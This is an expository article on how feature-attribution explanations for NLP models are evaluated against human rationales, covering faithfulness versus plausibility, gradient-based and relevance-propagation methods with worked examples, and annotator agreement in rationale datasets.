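# Evaluating Feature-Attribution Explanations Against Human Rationales, and the Quality of Explanation Metrics

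## Word attributions, human rationales and what makes an explanation good

A feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by scoring how important each part of the input was to that output. When the input is text, the parts are words, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map, with stronger colour on the words that mattered more. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language) have devised many ways to compute these scores, and they need a way to tell good scores from bad ones. One common test compares the high-scoring words with the words that people highlight as their reasons for the same answer. Researchers still disagree about what a close match shows about the model.

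The dispute has practical consequences. Lenders in the United States must state their principal reasons for turning down an applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to generate those reasons with explanation methods when an opaque model makes the decision. An applicant who receives convincing but wrong reasons will fix the wrong thing.

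### A classifier, a review and its scores

A text classifier is a model that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Before the model processes a text, software cuts it into units called tokens. The sentence "A slow start, but the acting is truly superb" has ten tokens if each word and the comma count as one, though many models split rarer words into several. The classifier then outputs a probability for each category. If it gives 0.95 to positive and 0.05 to negative, positive is the predicted class, and researchers measure how the 0.95 changes when they alter the input.

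An attribution for this prediction is a list of ten scores, one per token; gradient-based methods compute them from derivatives of the output. A high score on "superb" amounts to a claim that this classifier relied on "superb" when it labelled this sentence "positive". The claim doesn't cover whether the label is right, or what the classifier would do with "superb" in another review. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heat-maps as claims of this kind, which researchers can test. They also identify an assumption behind the format, that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. The word "but" shows why that is doubtful. On its own it expresses no opinion of the film. It makes "slow start" count for less than what follows, and a single score can't represent that effect.

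Some explanations omit the scores and give only a set of words, called a rationale. Shanklin and colleagues note that the usual way to turn an attribution into a rationale is to keep the *k* tokens with the highest scores.

A human rationale has the same form as an attribution, but it comes from a person. To justify the label "positive", an annotator reads the review and highlights "acting", "truly" and "superb". Writing 1 for each highlighted token and 0 for each of the others gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1), which can be compared with the attribution token by token. The attribution is meant to show why the classifier called the review positive. The annotator has never seen the classifier, so her highlights show only why a person would call it positive.

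### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. Benchmarks usually measure the explanation's overlap with human rationales instead, which is easier to score. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, asks annotators about both under one heading: do the highlighted words make sense, and would you have chosen similar ones? The answers can differ, since a reader may accept words she would not have picked herself.

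Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg referred to the "reasoning process" behind a prediction, while Shanklin and colleagues refer to the model's behaviour on a particular input. The second version is more modest and much easier to test, because anyone can change an input and observe the output, but there is no agreed description of a network's reasoning to compare an explanation with.

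An explanation's usefulness is how much it helps a person with a task. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) defines it as what the explanation adds to the prediction alone when someone has a decision to make. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) considers an explanation useful if it helps to predict how the model will answer new questions.

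An explanation can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. Plausibility is the easiest to produce on its own. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that has learned from human-written explanations and writes one for each prediction. For the film review, the equivalent is a second program that has learned from thousands of human highlights and marks whatever a person would mark to support the predicted label. It marks "acting", "truly" and "superb" even if the classifier relied on the comma. If the classifier had wrongly answered "negative", the program would have marked "slow start", which would also have looked plausible. Its highlights therefore don't help a reader judge when to distrust the classifier.

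Whether a faithful explanation is useful depends on the reader's task. Suppose a classifier has learned from a quirk in its training data to rely on "the" and "is". An accurate attribution gives those words the highest scores, and most people would find it absurd. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, show two heat-maps for a positive film review, one highlighting the words a person would expect and the other highlighting irrelevant words, and observe that both may be faithful to the models behind them. A filmgoer deciding whether to trust the label on the next review learns little from an attribution to "the" and "is", because nearly every review contains them. A developer looking for faults would find the same attribution very useful.

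Hong and Roth asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to predict how three smaller models would answer follow-up questions about a passage. Telling it which word or short span had mattered most to a model's earlier answer barely changed its rate of exactly correct predictions (by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points). Quoting the most influential sentence raised the rate by 9.9 to 16.9 points. Because the predictor was a language model, the results are only weak evidence about human readers.

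Usefulness without faithfulness sounds odd, and Jacovi and Goldberg had to invent a system to show it. Their heat-map falls on random content words when the model's answer is correct and on random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users of this system do better at their task, because the ugly explanations warn them off the wrong answers, yet the map has no connection with how the model decided. The explanations keep a little plausibility in the cases where the model is right. That is easy to remove: let the map mark "A" for a correct answer and the comma for a wrong one. Nobody would take either token for a reason, and a user who has learned the code still knows exactly when to accept the answer. (Such a system would have to know when the model errs, which is why it is fictional.)

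An explanation can be both plausible and faithful without being useful. In an example from Schlegel and colleagues, a person sees a misleading claim on social media and judges the attached explanation plausible and faithful, but may still share the claim.

The metrics researchers use to grade explanations can also be judged by their reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent a metric's results are across inputs, implementations and related metrics. Validity is whether the metric measures the property its users say it measures. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) borrows both ideas from the measurement of human traits such as intelligence. It separates them because an unreliable metric may be a sound idea poorly implemented, while an invalid one may work well as a measure of something else. For example, overlap with human highlights could be reliable but still be invalid as a measure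 of faithfulness.

### From training data to benchmark

Researchers first collected human rationales to train classifiers, with little concern for explanation. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted to learn more from each human-labelled example. One of them marked the phrases that supported each label in 1,800 film reviews, averaging between eight and nine per review. The team then made contrast copies of every review, each with one marked phrase deleted, and trained a linear classifier to be less confident about each copy than about the original. For a positive review *x* and its copy *v*, training penalized word weights *w* that violated *w*·*x* − *w*·*v* ≥ *μ*, where *μ* is a chosen margin. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

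In the same experiments, deleting the highlighted phrases from the training reviews hurt the ordinary classifier, as expected, but training on the highlighted phrases alone hurt it more. The unhighlighted text held plenty of usable evidence, so a classifier may be right to rely on it. This was an early reason for caution about grading models against such highlights. The highlights were originally meant to improve classifiers, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) still calls it an open question under which conditions human rationales do so.

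Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, turned the idea round and had the model produce the rationale. Their system consists of two neural networks. A generator selects some words of the text, and an encoder makes the prediction from those words only. If *z* is a string of ones and zeros that marks the selected words and *y* is the correct rating, training minimises the expected value of

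‖enc(*z*, *x*) − *y*‖² + λ₁‖*z*‖ + λ₂ Σ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|.

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises long selections, and the third penalises scattered ones, so the generator tends to select short phrases. Training uses no human rationales. Human annotations were used only for testing, on about 1,000 beer reviews marked to show which sentences concern the beer's appearance, smell or palate. Between 80% and 96% of the words that the better version extracted were in the right sentences, against 65% to 88% for a comparison model that selected words by attention, the weights with which a network combines its inputs. This measure is coarse, because any word in the right sentence counts as correct, even "the". Later benchmarks used a similar procedure, extracting words without human help and then grading them against human annotations.

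*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark that puts seven datasets with human rationales into one standard format. Their texts range from sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens to medical articles averaging 4,761, and include film reviews with highlights from Zaidan's line of work. The benchmark scores agreement with people separately from faithfulness, which it measures in two ways. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the selected words, the same edit that produced Zaidan's contrast copies. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only the selected words. If an explanation selects "acting", "truly" and "superb", the classifier's input is "A slow start, but the is" for comprehensiveness and "acting truly superb" for sufficiency. A faithful explanation should produce a large fall in the first case and a small one in the second.

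DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of scoring words in the film reviews, using the same classifier, built on the language model BERT, for all three. The methods were attention, simple gradients, and LIME, which deletes words at random and fits a simple model to the resulting changes. The agreement score in the table is higher when a method more consistently ranks the highlighted words above the others.

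| Source of the word scores | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Simple gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

On the film reviews, LIME's agreement with people is barely better than chance, but it has the best comprehensiveness of the three methods, and their order reverses between the two measures. This doesn't happen on every dataset. LIME came first on both measures on two of the others, one for checking facts and one for judging whether one sentence follows from another. But a researcher who had only the agreement scores for the film reviews would have picked attention, without knowing that removing LIME's words changes the classifier's output more.

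### The demand for a separate test of faithfulness

DeYoung and colleagues kept the two kinds of score separate and favoured neither. Jacovi and Goldberg, in what they call an opinion piece, argued that mixing them is dangerous. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model actually reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because it would give the judge no reason for suspicion.

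Most of their rules for testing faithfulness exclude human input. Human judges cannot rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Correct labels cannot be used to test it either, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. If the classifier calls the example review negative, the highlight on "acting", "truly" and "superb" justifies an answer the classifier did not give. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful, as the punctuation system illustrates.

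They also refuse to exempt models whose designers present them as inherently interpretable. This applies to the generator and encoder of Lei and colleagues, which DeYoung and colleagues regard as faithful by construction because the encoder receives only the extracted words. This is right about the encoder, but the generator processes the whole review before it selects any words, and the selected words do not explain why it selected them.

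Finally, Jacovi and Goldberg concede that an explanation is simpler than the model and so loses information, which means a determined critic can always find an input on which it misleads. They therefore wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, rather than classify it as simply faithful or unfaithful.

The distinction has become standard. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) repeats it and adopts ERASER's two measures of faithfulness. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) assumes that medical experts' rationales are plausible and uses sufficiency to check whether they are faithful to the model. The ban on human judges of faithfulness is less widely followed. *Disagreeing Rationales* has annotators rate faithfulness from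 1 to 5 after seeing the text, the highlighted words and the predicted label, which is too little information to show what the model relied on.

Metrics that do not rely on human judgments can also disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders, and that each can conflict with infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the change in output when the input changes. They argue that the general demand for faithfulness does not determine which changes to the input should count or how to combine the results, so whoever runs the test has to justify those choices by the explanation's purpose.

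## How gradient-based methods score each word

A derivative measures how fast an output changes as a numerical input changes. Words aren't numbers, so gradient-based saliency takes derivatives with respect to each token's embedding, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers that the model learned in training.

The model computes *f*, the output to be explained, from the embeddings of all the tokens together. In a classifier, *f* could be the score for "positive". Backpropagation then uses the chain rule to compute the gradient ∇ᵢ*f* for each token *i*, which contains one derivative for each number in the token's embedding *x*ᵢ. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every token. A heat map needs one number per word, so the method must reduce each gradient to a single score.

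The gradient norm does this by adding up the sizes of the derivatives and ignoring their signs:

score(*i*) = ‖∇ᵢ*f*‖₁

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, try both this version and one that adds up the squares. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

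score(*i*) = ∇ᵢ*f* · *x*ᵢ

A model simple enough to work out by hand shows how much these can differ. Its input has three words, with the embeddings (2, 1) for "superb", (−1, 1) for "slow" and (0, 1) for "the". The model averages the embeddings to get (1/3, 1), then takes the dot product with *w* = (1, 0), which gives an output of 1/3. The output depends only on the first number of each embedding, which in effect is the word's sentiment value.

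Each word makes up a third of the average, so all three words have a gradient of (1/3, 0) and a gradient norm of 1/3. Gradient times input gives 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 for "superb", −1/3 for "slow" and 0 for "the".

Both results are correct. The norm measures sensitivity, and this model would respond equally to a small change in any of the three embeddings. Gradient times input measures contribution, and here the three contributions add up to the output of 1/3. In a real network the norm varies from word to word because each gradient depends on the rest of the text, but it still measures sensitivity. Arras and colleagues likewise describe gradients as an explanation of the prediction's derivatives rather than of the prediction itself.

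A word's contribution depends on how the word is removed. Replacing the embedding of "superb" with zeros lowers the output from 1/3 to −1/3, a drop equal to the word's score. Deleting the word, so that the model averages only the other two embeddings, lowers the output to −1/2. Deleting "the" raises the output from 1/3 to 1/2, even though that word's score is 0.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

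Gradient times input works in the small model because the model is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how the method can fail when a model is not linear, using the one-variable function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). This function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so the gradient norm and gradient times input are both 0, even though only *x* could have produced the output.

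If a review contains several strong words of praise, a classifier could be saturated, meaning that its score for "positive" is already so high that a small change in any one of those words would make no difference.

Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects gradients on the way to the input as well as at the input itself. It needs a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and follows the straight line from there to the real input *x*:

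IG(*i*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢ*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) d*α*

For the saturated function with a baseline of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the integral is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals *f*(2) − *f*(0). The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

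In practice, software averages the gradient over a finite number of points. In this example, five evenly spaced points give a score of 0.8, and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise checking the total against the difference in outputs and adding points if the two don't match.

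Sundararajan et al. derived integrated gradients from axioms because they did not trust the available tests. If an attribution looks odd, either the model or the attribution method may be at fault, and they could find no experiment that separated the two. For example, in a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, integrated gradients gave the name "charles" credit for a prediction of "yes/no". They took this to be a quirk of the model. No annotator would highlight "charles", but that mismatch alone could not show whether the model or the method was at fault.

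The axioms also leave some room for preference between methods. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the input with the value 1. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value, attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

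### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time, until every input has a portion. The portions, called relevances, should add up to the same total at every layer. In a linear layer each unit receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed on the way forward. If unit *i* sends *z*ᵢⱼ to unit *j*, which has relevance *R*ⱼ, then

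*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

with a small constant *ε* in the denominator to prevent division by zero. In the three-word model the contributions are 2/3, −1/3 and 0 and the output is 1/3, so LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input. An activation function, which transforms one unit at a time, passes its relevance straight through.

LRP needs further rules for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their attention layers multiply attention weights by value vectors, which carry the tokens' content, and it is not obvious how to divide the relevance between the two. An early version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. A later version, AttnLRP, splits it equally between the weights and the values.

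*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in equal division. Take the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the 4 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 instead. The function and its gradients are the same in both cases, but the explanation depends on the order of multiplication. Sundararajan and colleagues had already used a different example to object that LRP can give different attributions to networks that behave identically.

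You et al. also compared the two versions with leave-one-out scores, which measure the change in output after removing one token. On BERT classifiers for film reviews, CP-LRP correlated better with these scores, but AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete many tokens in order of importance. This evidence is not enough to call CP-LRP more faithful. Leave-one-out also behaves oddly in the multiplication example, where it gives each number a score of 24, for a total of 72.

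LRP has a different origin from the gradient methods but is close to them in practice. Arras and colleagues prove that software can compute both versions as gradient times input, with modified derivatives at certain layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same shortcut, which takes one backward pass.

### Choices that change the scores

Choosing a method determines only part of the calculation. The table shows several other choices applied to the three-word model, whose behaviour does not change.

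| Calculation | superb | slow | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Gradient times input | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, without signs | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) for every word | 1/3 | −2/3 | −1/3 |
| Gradient times input, "positive" minus "negative" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The sign of a score can affect which words are selected for a rationale. Keeping the two highest signed scores selects "superb" and "the", because "slow" has a negative score. Keeping the two largest scores regardless of sign selects "superb" and "slow". An annotator marking support for "positive" would highlight only "superb", so the first selection is penalized for including a filler word and the second for including evidence against the label. Gradient norms have no sign, so this choice does not arise for them.

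Integrated gradients scores depend on the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, the scores in this linear model equal gradient times input. With (1, 1) at every position, "slow" becomes the strongest word and "the" counts against the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues would reject the second baseline because its output is 1, and they want an output near zero. For text, they recommend the all-zero embedding. No word has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so the all-zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

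*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) disputes this for models that write text one token after another. Such a model has never learned to treat zeros or padding tokens as missing information, so the path starts from an unfamiliar input. The paper's model is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens, so its mask token provides a baseline that appeared throughout training.

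The next choice is whether to differentiate a class's logit (its raw score) or the probability computed from the logits. Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for outputs between 0 and 1, while Arras and colleagues work with logits. With two classes, the gradient of the probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. That factor is 0.0475 when *p* is 0.95 and about 0.001 when *p* is 0.999. Because it is the same for every word, the factor doesn't change how words rank by gradient norm or gradient times input, but it makes the heat map much fainter when the prediction is very confident. Under integrated gradients, the factor varies along the path, so the ranking can change too.

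Explaining a single logit can also mislead, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Suppose the three-word model also has a logit for "negative", with weights (1, −1). Its value is −2/3, so "positive" still has the higher logit, at 1/3. The sentiment value of "superb" now raises both logits equally, so it doesn't favour either class. The words score 2/3, −1/3 and 0 when we explain the "positive" logit alone, but every word, even "the", scores 1/3 when we explain the difference between the two logits. The example is contrived, but it shows that "why positive?" and "why positive rather than negative?" can have different answers. An annotator choosing between two labels is probably answering the second question. Arras and colleagues explain a difference of logits in their tests, where a language model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb.

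The last step is to pool token scores into word scores, because annotators highlight whole words but a model may split a word such as "superb" into two tokens. If these score 0.3 and 0.2, the word gets 0.5 by addition, 0.25 by averaging and 0.3 by taking the maximum. Compared with an unsplit word that scores 0.4, "superb" ranks first under addition and second under the other two rules. Addition suits scores that represent shares of an output, and Arras and colleagues chose their two norms partly because they can be added. But addition also favours words with many pieces. With signed scores, pieces at 0.3 and −0.3 cancel out, so an influential word appears to have no effect.

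A reported level of agreement with human rationales therefore applies to the combination of a method and all these settings. Arras and colleagues also note that, without a known correct answer, users have no criterion for tuning settings such as the baseline. Agreement with people cannot serve as that criterion because it measures only plausibility.

### From classifiers to generated text

Generative language models produce passages instead of labels. Most are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and everything written so far. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each step as a classification with the whole vocabulary as its classes, so any attribution method for classifiers can explain a single step.

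Generated text is difficult to explain because the model produces it in many steps. A 100-token answer to a 500-token prompt has 100 attributions, and the last one covers 599 tokens, 99 of which the model generated. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) argued in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* that each generated token needs its own rationale. In a sentence about the US Supreme Court, they found that the language model GPT-2 could predict "constitutionality" from only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the". Their method, which uses no gradients, starts with no context and repeatedly adds the word that most raises the target's probability, until the target is the model's top prediction.

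For a yes-or-no question or a sentiment label, researchers can explain just the token that carries the answer, but the input still contains more than the review. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) applied LRP and gradient times input to four instruction-tuned models and found that the scores tend to fall on structural and formatting tokens. A model may well use these tokens to determine what kind of answer to give. Annotators never highlight them, so researchers have to decide whether to discard their scores before comparing the explanation with human rationales.

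*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) presents Grad-ELLM, a recent method for generation that applies the idea of gradient times input inside the attention layers. At each step, it takes the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to an attention layer's output and multiplies it by what each earlier token contributed to that output. It sets negative results to zero, then combines the scores across layers and generation steps. Because of the zeros, a word that counted against the chosen token looks the same as a word that had no effect.

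*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts integrated gradients to models that fill in a masked text over several rounds. In each round, the integration path runs from a layer's activations with the prompt masked to its activations with the prompt visible. The tokens generated so far stay fixed, so the scores reflect what the prompt adds.

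Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, drop gradients and score a prompt token by its effect on the probability of the entire response:

score = log [P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown)]

If the response has a probability of 0.4 with the token and 0.1 when the token is treated as unknown, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. To treat a token as unknown, the method averages over every token in the vocabulary that could replace it, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This replaces an arbitrary baseline embedding with the model's own predictions, but it requires a sum over the whole vocabulary.

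### HETA and second derivatives

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three quantities into one score for the influence of an earlier token *i* on a target token:

score(*i*) = *M*ᵢ (*β* *S*ᵢ + *γ* *I*ᵢ)

*M*ᵢ is a gate that traces attention from the target back through the layers, weights each path by the size of the value vectors, and scales the results to sum to 1 over all tokens. *S*ᵢ measures curvature using the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the target's log-probability. A full Hessian would be enormous, so the software multiplies it by random vectors of +1 and −1 and averages the size of the results. *I*ᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities shift when token *i* is masked. The weights *β* and *γ* both default to 0.5.

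With *M* = 0.2, *S* = 0.6, *I* = 0.4 and equal weights of 0.5 on *S* and *I*, HETA gives a token a score of 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.1. Halving the gate *M* halves the score, however much the output changes under masking. Equal weights don't guarantee that *S* and *I* influence the score equally, because *S* depends on the scale of the embeddings and *I* doesn't. All three quantities are non-negative, so HETA cannot distinguish words that support the target from words that oppose it.

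The formula doesn't include the ordinary gradient. Pramanik and colleagues justify using second derivatives with cases where gradients vanish, such as *f* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2) at the point (0, 0). The gradient there is zero, and so are integrated gradients from a baseline of (−1, −1), yet moving to (2.1, 0) raises the output to 0.1. This is a weak argument for second derivatives, because the function is flat around (0, 0) and they are zero there too. Integrated gradients also gives the right total, because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input. In the saturated example from Sundararajan and colleagues, masking would reveal the influence of *x*, but the Hessian would again be zero.

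Curvature doesn't help in the three-word model either. If a standard logistic function turns the model's output into a probability, the second derivatives of the log-probability are identical for "superb", "slow" and "the", so only the gate and the masking term could distinguish the words. It is also unclear what *S* covers. The main formula uses only the part of the Hessian for a token's own embedding, which leaves out interactions between words, such as the effect of "but" on "slow start", but the appendix defines *S* with the token's entire rows, which would include them.

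Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA beats nine other methods on every model and dataset they tested. In one test on the model GPT-J, HETA scores 10.3 for the effect of removing important tokens, and the best competitor scores 2.05. Huang and Chan show that this type of score can rise just because a method's attributions are larger on average, so HETA's lead needs to be checked with the same amount of text removed for each method.

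A second result is inconsistent with the published definition of its metric. Pramanik and colleagues built passages from a relevant and an irrelevant part and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 mark the words needed for the answer. The metric is the share of attribution on the marked words minus the share on the irrelevant part. The shares add up to at most 1, so the difference cannot exceed 1, but the reported averages for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10.

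## What annotators highlight and how far they agree

A human rationale is a measurement of someone's reasons and contains error, although researchers who compare attributions with rationales usually treat the rationale as the correct answer. Another annotator, or the same annotator with different instructions, might have highlighted other words. An attribution may therefore score badly because of a problem with the attribution or with the highlights.

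### What the instructions ask for

An annotator may highlight different words under different instructions, even if her opinion of the text stays the same. Suppose she reads the review "A slow start, but the acting is truly superb". If she has to highlight just enough to justify "positive", she could stop at "superb". If she has to highlight all the evidence, she would add "truly" and "acting", and perhaps "but", because it gives the praise more weight than the complaint. If she has to highlight exactly two words, she would probably choose "truly superb".

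*An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) describes a version of the first instruction. A rationale must be sufficient, so that a person could give the right answer from the highlighted words alone, and compact, so that removing any one of them would change the answer or make it hard to reach. Senior annotators score each rationale on both criteria. Compactness is a problem when the evidence is redundant. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", either word is enough, so the annotator has to leave one out arbitrarily. An attribution that credits both is then penalized for including the omitted word.

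Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, gave annotators a different instruction for each task. For sentiment, they asked people to mark every word that showed evidence for their chosen label. For common-sense questions, they asked people to mark each word whose removal would lower their confidence in their answer, a wording meant to keep rationales short. People marked 33.0% of the words in the common-sense questions, compared with 29.6% and 31.9% in the two sentiment datasets. Because the task changed along with the wording, these figures don't isolate the effect of the wording.

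In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) gave qualified crowdworkers different instructions for the same task in a controlled comparison. The instructions affected what the workers highlighted, and the workers' qualifications strongly affected the quality of the highlights. Some explanation methods also scored better against rationales produced under particular instructions, so the wording of a benchmark's annotation instructions can favour one method over another.

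Studies also differ in whose label the annotator justifies. Brandl and Eberle use two sets of highlights for film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). In the set from Jakobsen and colleagues, people chose a label and then justified it. In the other, two linguistically trained native speakers per language received the correct label and marked the words that supported it. Jakobsen and colleagues prefer the first procedure because people are bad at explaining other people's choices. However, some annotators then choose the wrong label, and Brandl and Eberle discard the highlights that justify it.

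For some labels, annotators have no specific words to highlight. An annotator can mark the insult in an offensive post, but no particular word makes a post inoffensive. Jakobsen and colleagues therefore drop sentences whose official label is "neutral".

### The main datasets

The table lists the most important datasets for this comparison. Zaidan and colleagues began the Movie Reviews dataset, and the last row covers the three collections that Jakobsen and colleagues re-annotated.

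| Dataset | Texts | Task | People highlighting each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 1,800 film reviews | Positive or negative | 1 for most reviews |
| e-SNLI | About 570,000 sentence pairs | Does one sentence follow from the other, contradict it, or neither? | Up to 3 |
| HateXplain | 20,148 social-media posts | Hate speech, offensive or normal | 2–3 |
| HateBRXplain | About 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments | Offensive or not | 2 |
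| RaFoLa | 989 news articles | Signs of forced labour | 2 for 100 articles, otherwise 1 |
| Climate-Fever subset | 520 Wikipedia snippets | Does the snippet support or refute a claim? | 3 |
| Jakobsen and colleagues | 1,243 sentences and questions | Sentiment and common sense | 6 |

Most reviews in Movie Reviews have highlights from only one person, so agreement can be estimated only from the sample that other people also marked. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collected highlights only for posts that most annotators called hateful or offensive, so just 11,415 of its posts have them.

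The share of highlighted words also varies. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* gives averages of 19% for HateXplain, 21% for e-SNLI and 46% for SST. The SST figure is high partly because the original annotators rated the sentiment of individual phrases, and researchers later converted those ratings into word-level rationales. When Jakobsen and colleagues asked for evidence directly, annotators marked 29.6% of the words in a sample of SST sentences. Both kinds of marks are called "rationales", but the converted ratings show which phrases carry sentiment, not which words people would cite as evidence.

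### Krippendorff's alpha

Two annotators who each highlight a few words will agree on most of the text simply because both left it blank. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same marks were placed at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

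Suppose one annotator marks "acting", "truly" and "superb" in the ten-token review and another marks only "truly" and "superb". They disagree on one token in ten, so *D*ₒ is 0.1. Between them they made 20 decisions, 5 to highlight and 15 to leave blank. The probability that two decisions drawn at random from the 20 differ is 2 × 5 × 15 / (20 × 19), or about 0.39, and alpha is 1 − 0.1/0.39, or about 0.75. If the second annotator had marked nothing, the two would still agree on 70% of the tokens, but alpha would be −0.12.

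*Disagreeing Rationales* reports alpha for both labels and rationales in the two hate-speech datasets.

| Dataset | Alpha for labels | Alpha for rationales |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Annotators agree slightly more about the words than about the label in HateXplain, but less about the words than about the label in HateBRXplain. Little can be concluded from this difference, because labels involve one decision per post and rationales one decision per word, so chance agreement means something different for each. The datasets also differ in language, number of classes and annotators (crowdworkers for HateXplain, two experts for HateBRXplain). The safer conclusion is that annotators disagree substantially about highlights in both datasets.

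This disagreement limits how high any attribution can score. *Disagreeing Rationales* also measures the overlap between annotators, dividing the number of words both marked by the number either marked, and gets 0.35 and 0.67. (The paper labels both figures HateBRXplain, but the lower one presumably belongs to HateXplain.) If two people's highlights overlap by 0.35 on average, an attribution that copies one person's highlights will also average about 0.35 against the other's.

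Agreement figures from different papers are hard to compare. Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain when describing how annotators voted on labels, but Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, quotes the same figure as agreement on rationales. For RaFoLa, Brandl and Eberle report an overlap of 0.73, which isn't corrected for chance. For Climate-Fever, they report a Cohen's kappa of 0.36, which measures agreement between pairs of annotators and corrects for chance. They attribute the difficulty of Climate-Fever to vague claims, such as one that says the polar bear population has been growing but doesn't say where or when. For e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority of the three, which inflates agreement because each annotator's own marks helped form the majority.

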